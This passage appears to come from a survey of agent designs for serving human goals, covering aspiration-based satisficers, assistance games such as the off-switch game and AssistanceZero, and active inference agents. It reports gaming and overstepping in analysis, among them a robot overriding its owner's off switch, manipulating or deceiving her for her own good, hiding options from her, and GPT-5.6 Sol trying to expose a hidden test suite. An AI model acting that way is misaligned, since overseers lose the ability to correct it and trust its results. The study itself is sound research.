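Capping the utility itself prevents some odd choices. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies an agent with a threshold of 9. An agent that maximises the expected value of "paperclips, up to 9" would reject this gamble. But Armstrong points out that such an agent is still a maximiser, and might count its paperclips obsessively to become slightly surer that it has enough.

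### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig helped to start, removes the incentive to exceed the threshold. Its agents aim for an expected return equal to a target, called an *aspiration*. If one action is worth 4 and another 16, an agent with a target of 10 takes each half the time, because 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. With a target of 13, it takes the higher-value action 75% of the time. A maximiser would always take that action and get 16, which overshoots both targets.

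In a longer task, the agent has to work out what to aim for at each later step. The obvious method, subtracting the reward already received from the target, can fail. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. After a 15, the agent can't gain or lose anything more. After a 1, it can still get anything from 0 to 9. Subtraction makes it aim for 9 more, so its total is either 15 or 10, which averages 12.5 instead of the target of 10.

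*Aspiration rescaling* instead passes on the target's position between the worst and best achievable results. In this example, the lowest possible expected total is (15 + 1)/2 = 8 and the highest is (15 + 10)/2 = 12.5, so a target of 10 lies 4/9 of the way up. After a 1, the agent can add at most 9 more, so it aims to add 4/9 of that, which is 4. It ends up with 15 or 5, an average of 10. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* proves a performance guarantee for an algorithm that passes targets down through time, and the guarantee holds whenever the goal is feasible.

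This was harder for agents that have to learn. In 2023 the project adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each situation. A simple version gave unpredictable results when it always aimed for a return a fixed fraction of the way from that of the worst action to that of the best. In one two-step problem with a maximum return of 20, aiming halfway at each step earned 5.

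Versions with an overall target did well when the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines, but less well in small grid worlds. An agent with a target needs accurate reward estimates, whereas a maximiser only needs to identify the best action. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents took the highest-reward actions at the start of each episode and overshot the target. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode.

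Subtraction was more reliable than rescaling, despite its flaw, because it let the agents recover from bad estimates. Rescaling caught up on the slot machines and in a boat-racing grid after a million training steps, once the agents learned their upper and lower limits separately. These agents still did poorly in an empty grid. The project then switched to agents that plan with a given model of the world, and its members found that these worked much better.

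Meeting a target on average doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with a target of 10 could meet it on average by taking a 1% chance of earning 1,000, or by tossing a coin to decide between building a maximiser that will earn 16 and doing something harmless that earns 4. SatisfIA's researchers therefore want agents to choose among acceptable actions using separate safety criteria, such as how much a plan could change the world. As of 2024, the project's scope excluded agents that get others to maximise for them. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* sketches how to set targets for several quantities at once, such as how many apples to buy and how much money to spend.

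### Predicting what people will approve of

In a 2026 proposal, the designer describes the goal in plain language instead of specifying a reward function. The agent queries a question-answering model for the best action in the current situation, then takes that action. The model learns by ordinary supervised training, first on text and then on questions with known answers. Because this training data reflects human judgements, the model's answer should predict what people will consider best in hindsight.

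This is safe only if the model predicts the world without trying to make its predictions come true. To test for this, the proposal has a tester ask the model whether the next card put on the table will be a heart. The tester explains that the card will be the queen of hearts if the model answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". "Yes" is therefore certain to be correct, while "no" is correct 75% of the time. According to the proposal, a pure predictor should answer "no". But a pure predictor that expected itself to answer "yes" would correctly predict a heart, so the test doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of model.

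The author acknowledges that the same circularity affects actions. If an action would manipulate the owner into approving of it, a prediction that she will approve is correct. The author suggests training the model on such cases with the honest action as the right answer, and having earlier versions of the model and a person check new training data, but concedes that these examples might not cover every situation and that small errors could accumulate from one version to the next. The plan also requires the model to learn continually from experience and to focus its learning on the question it is about to answer, and the author considers both problems unsolved.

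People can also misjudge an outcome in hindsight without being manipulated. If the dish robot hides a chipped glass at the back of the cupboard, its owner may judge the evening a success. Because the proposal defines the best action as the one with the highest expected utility, a perfect predictor would recommend whatever people would expect a good maximiser to do. The proposal changes where the agent's standard comes from without limiting how hard the agent optimises for it.

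## Can reward maximisation itself serve a human whose goal is unknown?

In an *assistance game*, the robot's standard also comes from a person, but here it is a fact about her that the robot has to discover. The robot still maximises expected reward, though the reward is the person's and only she knows what it is.

The standard definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in a shared environment. A parameter θ is drawn at the start from a distribution that both players know, and it determines the reward for each state and pair of actions. Only the human observes θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions at every step, and they share the same reward. The robot serves the human's tastes rather than adopting them, so if she likes coffee in the morning, it brings her coffee instead of getting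 some for itself.

If we know how the person behaves for each possible θ, the robot's side of the game is a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ and in which her actions are observations. When the dish robot's owner carries a glass to the table, the robot learns something about where she wants the glasses. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had already analysed this version, which they called a hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In their model the person is part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make her a player who can choose her actions with the robot in mind, which gives her a reason to teach it.

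### When to ask and when to defer

Suppose the robot has to put the glasses either in the cupboard or on the table. The right choice gives a reward of +1 and the wrong one −1. The robot can first ask the owner, who always answers correctly, but the interruption reduces its reward by 0.2. If the robot has confidence p in its better guess, acting on that guess has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Asking first has a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. So the robot asks unless its confidence exceeds 0.9.

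The robot seeks information only because this raises its expected reward, as when it checked the indicator light. If it could not learn more about θ, its uncertainty would make no difference, and it would maximise the average of the possible rewards.

The threshold depends on the stakes and on how reliable the owner's answers are. If the penalty for a wrong choice were 10 instead of 1, the robot would ask until it was 98% sure. If the owner's answers were right only 90% of the time, and the robot could ask only once, it would ask only if it was less than 80% sure.

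The same reasoning can make a robot leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let a person stop it. With the same rewards of +1 for a good plan and −1 for a bad one, and a probability p that the plan is good, acting immediately is worth 2p − 1 and switching off is worth 0. If the person stops every bad plan and no good ones, waiting for her decision is worth p, which is higher than both unless the robot is certain whether the plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

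But if the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. This is better than acting only when p < 1 − e, so the robot defers only when its confidence in the plan is lower than the owner's accuracy. Overriding an unreliable human may be what we want from a self-driving car with a toddler on board, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a machine that shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the decision to defer depends on how well the robot estimates its own uncertainty, so a robot that is 99% sure for bad reasons will also override an owner who is right 95% of the time.

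### Learning a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A robot could watch its owner do a task, infer the owner's reward function and then act on it, but the most efficient way to do a task is often a poor way to teach it.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expected this would infer only that she preferred staples, perhaps strongly, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each,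 worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than expert demonstrations on every measure. A designer should therefore expect experienced users to violate the assumption that they behave optimally.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that solving a single POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players, gives the best pair of policies. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so its instruction to the human has to specify an action for every possible θ. With 5 actions and 10 possible goals, it has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, instructions to choose from at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018)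 removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant, including θ. Its method also works for people who are not fully rational.

The robot still has to plan over its beliefs. Fern and colleagues prove that this planning is PSPACE-complete, even if the robot knows how the person behaves and the environment contains no randomness. No efficient algorithm is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. In their proof, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. They consider such cases pathological, so the theorem doesn't rule out good methods for ordinary ones.

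They also describe conditions under which a short-sighted helper does almost as well as one that knows the goal. The person has to be competent on her own and accept any useful help, and help must never do harm, which excludes a robot that can break glasses. The helper offers whichever step is most likely to suit her. Each rejected offer rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so the average number of missed chances to help is at most the entropy of the distribution over goals, measured in bits. For eight equally likely goals, that limit is 3.

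Another shortcut, called QMDP, scores each action as if the goal will become known immediately afterwards. A robot using it has no reason to ask a question if asking carries a penalty and waiting does not. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares QMDP with a method that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursues it. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another likely goal out of reach, QMDP kept both reachable and the random method did not. But in one problem where the system had inferred the wrong goals, QMDP failed, while the random method sometimes helped.

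### A building game with 10^400 goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400, based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1. The site measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

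Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the reward. Early in training, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best variant built 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

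AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search. Its network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, and averages the reward over the houses the person might want. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced a simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training.

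The assistant trains with a simulated person, and they compared eight ways of simulating one. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people made better predictions, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with search. With one of these as the simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues compared three kinds of assistant:

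| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict human actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| Then also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

They then tested the assistants with real people, each of whom built the same house several times. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Several were impressed that it removed the remaining incorrect blocks after they had removed one or two.

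This is good evidence that approximate methods can handle an enormous number of goals. The game makes this easier, because the goal is always a house, houses share a lot of structure, and the computer can score every block exactly. The imitation baseline also had little data to learn from, only nine recorded sessions of an expert helping. The study includes no assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single move in a building game on its own.

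Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The goal could be a written task that another model judges, or a set of tests that a program has to pass. They expect such an assistant to ask clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive its user, since fooling her wouldn't satisfy the judge. Nobody has yet shown that it would behave this way, and the judge or the tests would themselves be a proxy for what she wants. A capable model might exploit that proxy, much as GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose a hidden test suite in METR's evaluation.

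### Settling the goal in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of assistance games that a simple procedure solves exactly. In the paper's example, two blocks already form a tower, and the person and the robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, A would have been impossible. So she can't get A whatever she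 does. This is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below a third, however rational it assumes her to be.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that she chose her move with its response in mind, an idea from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that fits only B. She put it at the side, so the robot becomes certain that she wants A and completes the right shape.

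The procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. It works only if each goal has a move that a person would choose for that goal and no other, and making that move must leave her no worse off. Since two goals can't share such a move, there can't be more goals than the person has moves. The building game has over 10^400 goals and only about 20,000 moves, so one move can't identify the goal there. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational.

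A person who wants B but isn't thinking about the robot might put her block at the side, and the pragmatic robot would then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that responds strongly to a person's moves gives her more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. Their argument is convincing for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her, but a new user would have to learn this through mistakes.

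### Learning together over many rounds

The players can also develop a convention through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a short game that the players repeat. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. With 10 possible preferences, 5 human actions and 4 assistant actions, there are 5¹⁰ × 4⁵, or 10 billion, pairs of policies. The paper's algorithms avoid checking every pair, and their running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

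They guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. With a maximum reward of 1 per round, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2), which averages 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

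The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm of her own, which few people would do with a dish robot. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which reveals much of what an assistance game is supposed to hide. In practice, the reward signal would probably be a rating or a sensor reading, which the assistant could learn to manipulate.

### When the model of the person is wrong

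To learn from what someone does, the robot needs a model of how goals lead to actions. Suppose the dish robot starts with even odds on whether she wants the glasses on the table or in the cupboard, and assumes that she leaves them where she wants them 90% of the time. After finding glasses on the table two nights in a row, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 99% sure that she wants them there. This is above the 90% threshold, so it stops asking. But perhaps she wants them in the cupboard and is too tired in the evenings to put them away.

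One remedy is for the robot to treat the person's biases as unknown too. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant infers both the person's reward and her biases, and it only gives advice, which she can ignore. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses an explicit model of how a person remembers and forms beliefs, so the assistant can suggest an action or remind her of something she saw earlier.

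Suppose the dish robot adds the hypothesis "she wants them in the cupboard but is usually too tired", with the same prior probability as the others. After two nights of glasses on the table, it is about 50% sure that she wants them there, so it asks, as it should. But if a tired person leaves glasses on the table as often as someone who wants them there, watching for more evenings will never distinguish the two. Broadening the model protects the robot from false confidence, but the robot also learns less from her behaviour.

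Even if a person acts without bias, many reward functions are consistent with her behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. A robot can tolerate some of this ambiguity, since it only needs to know enough about the reward to choose a good action, and it can resolve more by asking. The ambiguity is harder to handle when the possible rewards favour the same actions in every situation the robot has seen but different actions in a new one. Putting away dishes for years won't teach a robot what its owner would want rescued from a fire. Another approach is for the robot to protect her ability to reach many goals without guessing which one she has.

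Even an assistant that correctly models a fallible person may have an incentive to interfere with what she observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows this for a person who is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she usually chooses well but makes mistakes, most often when the options are close in value. Suppose three places for a glass are worth 1, 0 and 0 to her, and she picks each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. She chooses the best place 58% of the time, but 73% of the time if the assistant hides one of the other two from her, so it hides one to raise her reward. This is trivial with glasses, but a more capable assistant could use the same reasoning to decide what people are allowed to know.

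### Is there a reward to find?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) questions whether the person has a reward function at all. The first of three philosophical ideas in the argument is David Hume's observation that facts alone don't establish what ought to be. Someone may make the same choice out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and more data about choices doesn't settle which ones the robot should respect. Assistance games assume that the person has a utility function and then estimate it, which Spizzirri thinks moves the problem elsewhere without solving it.

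The second idea is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, a person's values violate the completeness axiom, so no utility function can fully represent them. Keeping several objectives separate only delays the difficulty, because the robot eventually has to act, and its action favours one value over another. The third idea is that a powerful system changes the world for which its designers specified its values. Spizzirri's example is an assistant that must get its user's consent. It becomes so good at building rapport that she approves things she would otherwise have refused.

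The argument from Berlin gives no reason to prefer expected free energy or empowerment, because any agent has to choose between values when it acts, whether or not it has a reward function. Berlin's view is also disputed, though influential. Researchers can also relax the assumption of a complete ranking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the off-switch game for people who have limited rationality and can't compare some options. A robot could leave those choices to its owner, although Spizzirri replies that this doesn't scale to every decision.

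Spizzirri also concedes that the trap affects only specifications that have stopped updating. An assistance game partly escapes it because the robot keeps revising its belief about θ. But in the standard definition θ itself never changes, and the robot can't discover a goal that its designer left off the list of possibilities.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the person's preference to change in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game starts. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if an adversary chooses each preference in response to earlier rounds. In the consent example, the user's preferences also respond to what the assistant has done, although an ordinary user isn't an adversary. If the assistant's reward depends on whatever she comes to want, it could also gain by steering her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

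## How can a human partner's goals enter an active inference agent?

A designer can encode a person's goal in an active inference agent's prior preferences, which determine what the agent tries to bring about, or treat it as a hidden state, which the agent tries to infer. The choice affects whether the agent has a reason to ask the person what she wants.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose the dish robot's owner wants a hot drink and is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The robot can serve either drink or ask whether she wants tea, and she always answers truthfully.

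A designer writes two sets of preferences for a robot that serves a human partner. If the partner wants tea, the robot should give a probability of 0.60 to serving tea, 0.01 to serving coffee, and 0.195 to each of the answers "yes" and "no". If the partner wants coffee, the 0.60 and the 0.01 swap places. Since the designer doesn't know which set applies, the robot gets their average, which is 0.305 for each drink and 0.195 for each answer.

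Serving tea leads to one certain outcome, so its expected free energy is −ln 0.305 = 1.187 nats, and coffee scores the same. Asking scores −ln 0.195 = 1.635 nats and brings no information gain, because nothing in the robot's model of the world depends on what she wants. The robot therefore serves a drink at random and is wrong half the time, even if she tells it unprompted that she wants tea.

Another designer makes the partner's goal a hidden state with two values. The robot now prefers to see her satisfied (0.60) and not unsatisfied (0.01), with 0.195 for each answer as before. Serving a drink immediately scores 2.558 on preferences alone, the average of 0.511 and 4.605. Her reaction would also reveal her goal, and subtracting this information gain of 0.693 brings the score to 1.865. Asking brings the same information gain and scores 1.635 − 0.693 = 0.942, the lower score, so the robot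 asks. Once it knows the answer, serving the right drink scores 0.511 and asking again scores 1.635, so it serves.

Asking would still score better without the information gain, at 1.635 against 2.558. The connection the robot's model makes between her answer and her satisfaction matters most here.

### How close is this to an assistance game?

In an assistance game, the robot also treats the person's goal as unknown. To compare this robot with the active inference robot, we can give it the log preferences as its reward. If either robot has confidence p in its better guess, serving has an expected loss of 0.511p + 4.605(1 − p), and asking has a loss of 1.635. Serving is better once p exceeds about 0.73, so both robots ask until then. Information gain doesn't change this threshold, because her answer and her reaction to a drink are equally informative.

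The two robots behave differently when a question is informative but useless. Suppose both know that she wants tea, but they make it badly and satisfy her only 85% of the time. Serving has an expected score of 0.85 × 0.511 + 0.15 × 4.605 = 1.125, where lower is better, and reveals nothing new about her. The robots' models also give a 50% chance that she slept well, which has no bearing on the tea. Asking about her sleep scores 1.635 without the information gain and 0.942 with it. The active inference robot counts the information gain, so with time for only one move, it asks how she slept and leaves her without a drink. The assistance-game robot ignores the information gain and serves the tea.

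The active inference robot has a preference about what it observes, so a polite smile from its human partner would satisfy it even if her goal had not been met. The agent that taped a picture of the prize over its camera had the same problem. In an assistance game, the robot treats a smile only as evidence about what its partner wants. Giving the active inference robot a preference over hidden states instead would remove this difference. Either way, someone has to list the partner's possible goals and model how she reveals them.

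### Well-being as model evidence

Da Costa and colleagues, whose sketch of Asimov's First Law gave a robot a preference for low harm, propose a more general definition of what is good for a person. If d is the data she has received and P is her generative model, then

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm.

Harm to the human partner is therefore the surprise of her observations under her own model. If she gives an observation a probability of 0.6, it harms her by 0.51 nats. If she gives it 0.01, it harms her by 4.61 nats. A machine is aligned with her if its behaviour is probable under her model. The definition relies on the idea that an agent's model in active inference describes how things *should* go as well as how they do go. Da Costa and colleagues say this idea is fairly established in the active inference literature.

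People can expect things they don't want. Suppose someone with chronic pain gives a probability of 0.9 to waking up in pain. If "her model" means her forecasts, a painful morning harms her by 0.105 nats and a painless one by 2.303, so a robot that minimised harm would hide her painkillers. An active inference researcher could reply that her model also contains a fixed prior for a body without pain, like the one for body temperature, and that harm should be measured against this prior. The robot would then have to separate her preferences from her forecasts, and her behaviour may not reveal the difference. She might cancel a walk because she dislikes walking or because she expects it to hurt.

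The measure also depends on how finely her model divides the world. A person who distinguishes eight equally likely kinds of morning has a surprise of ln 8 = 2.08 nats every day, and one who distinguishes only two has a surprise of 0.69, but the first isn't three times worse off. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate depends on how coarsely the robot represents her, and propose using Bayesian model selection to find the level that gives the most accurate and least complex model of her. That may improve the robot's model of her mornings, but it doesn't make her surprise comparable with anyone else's.

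Under this definition, a robot could also raise her well-being by making her life monotonous, for example by putting her in a dark room. Similarly, an agent that minimises its own surprise might go into a dark room itself.

### A First Law for an empathetic agent

Da Costa and colleagues call an agent *empathetic* if it has beliefs about another agent's mental states. Such an agent could learn a human partner's model by observing what she sees and does, assuming that she minimises expected free energy or follows some other objective, and inferring which model would explain her behaviour. This extends the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, because the agent has to infer her beliefs about the world as well as her goals. The inference would be much easier if the agent could assume that she thinks as it does, but a person and a machine are unlikely to think alike.

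Predicting the human partner's responses also makes planning harder. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the agent uses a form of sophisticated inference whose search tree alternates between its own actions and the other agent's. If each has four actions, with two possible observations after each action, one round has 64 branches, compared with 8 when the agent plans over only its own actions. Three rounds have 262,144 branches, compared with 512.

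For the First Law, Da Costa and colleagues keep only one external variable in the expected free energy, the person's harm h. With C(h) for the preferred distribution over harm, the score of an action a is

G(a) = KL[q(h|a) ‖ C(h)] − E[ln p(o|h)].

The designer makes high harm improbable under C, for example by having the probability fall exponentially as harm increases. The second term, ambiguity, favours situations where the robot can easily tell how she is. This could lead the robot to ask her, or to watch her all the time.

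The first term has the same flaw that led a robot to drop one tray in five. If C assigns a probability of 0.09 to mild harm and 0.01 to severe harm, the robot scores best on this term by allowing mild harm exactly 9% of the time and severe harm exactly 1% of the time.

The robot also plans only as far ahead as it estimates its human partner does. Da Costa and colleagues note that people may want protection from events they can't foresee. They suggest that the problem shrinks when a robot serves several people, because it should then plan as far ahead as the most far-sighted of them.

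They expect the robot to learn obedience from the First Law, without a separate rule, because disobeying an order surprises the person who gave it and they treat surprise as harm. But they concede that the robot would do what makes her better off even against her explicit orders or without her knowledge. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand people well enough. This is sensible, but the limit comes from outside the objective. The robot in the off-switch game also overrides its owner when its confidence in its plan exceeds her accuracy in judging it, so maximising model evidence doesn't solve the problem of robots overriding people either.

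Da Costa and colleagues also concede that a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, as with white lies. The definition of harm can favour such lies. If a patient is 90% sure that her medical results are fine, bad news harms her by 2.303 nats and a reassuring lie by 0.105. The lie therefore counts as less harmful unless the agent looks far enough ahead to include her finding out.

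An implementation would need agents that can represent others with different generative models, which Da Costa and colleagues call "a capability that remains to be developed".

### Learning preferences from demonstrations

A less ambitious method skips the person's model of the world and learns preferences from what an expert does. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) train a network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one, and use the predicted distribution as the agent's preferences. If the expert moves left from some position 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, the agent's log preference for the position on the left is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats higher than for the position on the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the log preference plus an information term.

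Preferences that depend on the current situation are useful when an agent must first move away from its goal to reach it. In Mountain Car, the car has to back away from the hilltop to gain speed. A fixed preference for being near the top penalises this move, whereas a record of an expert's behaviour shows when to make it.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and two other classic control tasks. They learned the preferences from 5,000 pairs of observations and ran each experiment 50 times. They report that learned preferences worked better than fixed ones, most clearly in Mountain Car. The information term made no significant difference, though in a pole-balancing task the agent at first learned faster without it. These comparisons need some caution because the labels in the paper's discussion don't match its list of settings. The method also beat a standard inverse reinforcement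 learning algorithm on the two tasks used for that comparison, but copying the expert's actions did about as well as the method in Mountain Car and better in pole-balancing.

The experts were trained reinforcement learning agents, so the experiments don't test whether the method can recover what a person wants. The method treats whatever the expert usually sees next as what the expert prefers. If the owner drinks tea all week because the coffee has run out, the robot learns a preference for tea.

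It also learns the preference from her point of view. In the experiments, the expert and the learner controlled the same car, so their observations meant the same thing. A robot that copied its owner's preferred observations at breakfast would try to get the tea for itself. Assistance games avoid this mistake, as does making her satisfaction the preferred outcome.

### When every agent has its own goals

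The robot could instead keep its own preferences, and the designer could make its interests fit with the owner's. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of gut bacteria, which are generally aligned with their host without modelling it. They suggest engineering agents that move a group towards a *free-energy equilibrium*, a joint policy in which every agent minimises its own free energy given what the others do. *Free-Energy Equilibria* introduced the concept for agents with limited rationality and possibly wrong models of the world. It proposed studying cooperation by comparing such an equilibrium with the result of minimising everyone's free energy jointly.

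The prisoner's dilemma shows how different the two can be. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player's preferred probability for an outcome is proportional to the exponential of their payoff, and each player minimises the KL divergence from their predicted distribution over outcomes to their preferred one. At equilibrium, each player cooperates 23% of the time. If a mediator instead chose both players' probabilities of cooperating to minimise the sum of their divergences, each would cooperate 69% of the time.

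A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) prove that, under bounded rationality and limits on what each agent knows, the stationary points of a group's collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) warns that a game typically has many equilibria, and that a group may settle into one where a few agents control the others to their detriment. Reaching an equilibrium is therefore evidence of alignment only if someone has shown that the equilibrium is a good one.

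Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, change what the agents value. Each agent minimises

(1 − λ)G_self + λG_other,

where λ is the weight it puts on its partner's outcomes. With the payoffs above, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate gives up 2 points by cooperating and gains 3 for the partner, so cooperation scores better once λ exceeds 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it gives up 1 point and gains 4 for the partner, and the threshold falls to 0.2.

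In simulations of 100 rounds, two agents that learned to predict each other but had λ = 0 never cooperated. With λ = 0.6, the same learning method led to mutual cooperation in 95% of rounds. But an agent with λ = 0.6 also kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, and fell about 5 points behind in each round. Predicting the partner better didn't prevent this, because 0.6 is above both thresholds.

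The experiment clearly shows that understanding someone is different from caring about them, a distinction Da Costa and colleagues also make about empathy. It provides little support for active inference in particular, because G_self and G_other in these simulations are expected payoffs with the sign reversed. The agent therefore maximises a weighted sum of two rewards, with a bonus in some versions for information about its partner's λ. An assistance game is the case in which the robot puts all its weight on the person's payoff. Being exploitable by its owner is then close to what the robot is for, but a robot that cared as much about everyone it met might give its owner's glasses to a stranger who asked for them.

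### Asking a user instead of taking orders

Researchers in human-computer interaction have a more practical reason to infer goals, because people often know what they want but can't easily specify how to get it. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguish several ways to use active inference. A designer can model the user as an active inference agent, build the system as one, or put one between the two as an interface. In the most elaborate version, the system plans with an active inference model of the user inside its own model. The paper is theoretical and includes no implementation. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) takes the first approach and models someone reading a chart or other visualisation.

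*Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that infers a user's goal from feedback on proposed plans. A simulated arm with three to six links has to touch two of four objects at once, and only the user knows which two. Before each movement, a controller generates 32 or 64 candidate plans. A second program, the broker, shows the user the plan on which it expects feedback to be most informative. The user replies "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", the broker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the controller plans again. There are six possible pairs, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and each reply provides at most 1 bit, so the broker needs at least three replies to guarantee that it identifies the pair.

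The controller receives only the probability that each object is a target, and multiplies the penalty for missing the object by that probability. An object that is 50% likely to be a target therefore keeps half its penalty. The designer of the first tea robot instead averaged preferred probabilities, which hid the penalty for the wrong drink.

The arm managed the task at every length, but succeeded less often than when the controller knew the targets from the start. The broker didn't always identify the right pair, but the arm could still succeed because touching the wrong objects as well carried no penalty, whereas in a kitchen it could break glasses.

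Paterson and colleagues describe the work as an initial demonstration, and the simulated user makes the test easy. It answers according to the same model of behaviour that the broker assumes, so the broker is never tested on a person who behaves differently. The system also asks a question before every movement, and its objective doesn't account for the user's patience. The controller's information gain was switched off, so the result combines Bayesian questioning with a planner that maximises expected log preference, which is effectively reward maximisation.

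### Whose preferences does a conversational agent serve?

A system can model the user as a hidden state without adopting the user's goals. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2026) presents PUMA, which uses a language model to hold counselling conversations. A user who mentions taking a new medication for two weeks might be anxious about side effects, confidently tracking their progress, or thinking of stopping. PUMA keeps a belief about this state, predicts how each possible reply would change it, and picks the reply with the lowest expected free energy. On benchmarks for counselling and motivational interviewing, PUMA predicted users' states more reliably than the language-model baselines and led to better long-term outcomes.

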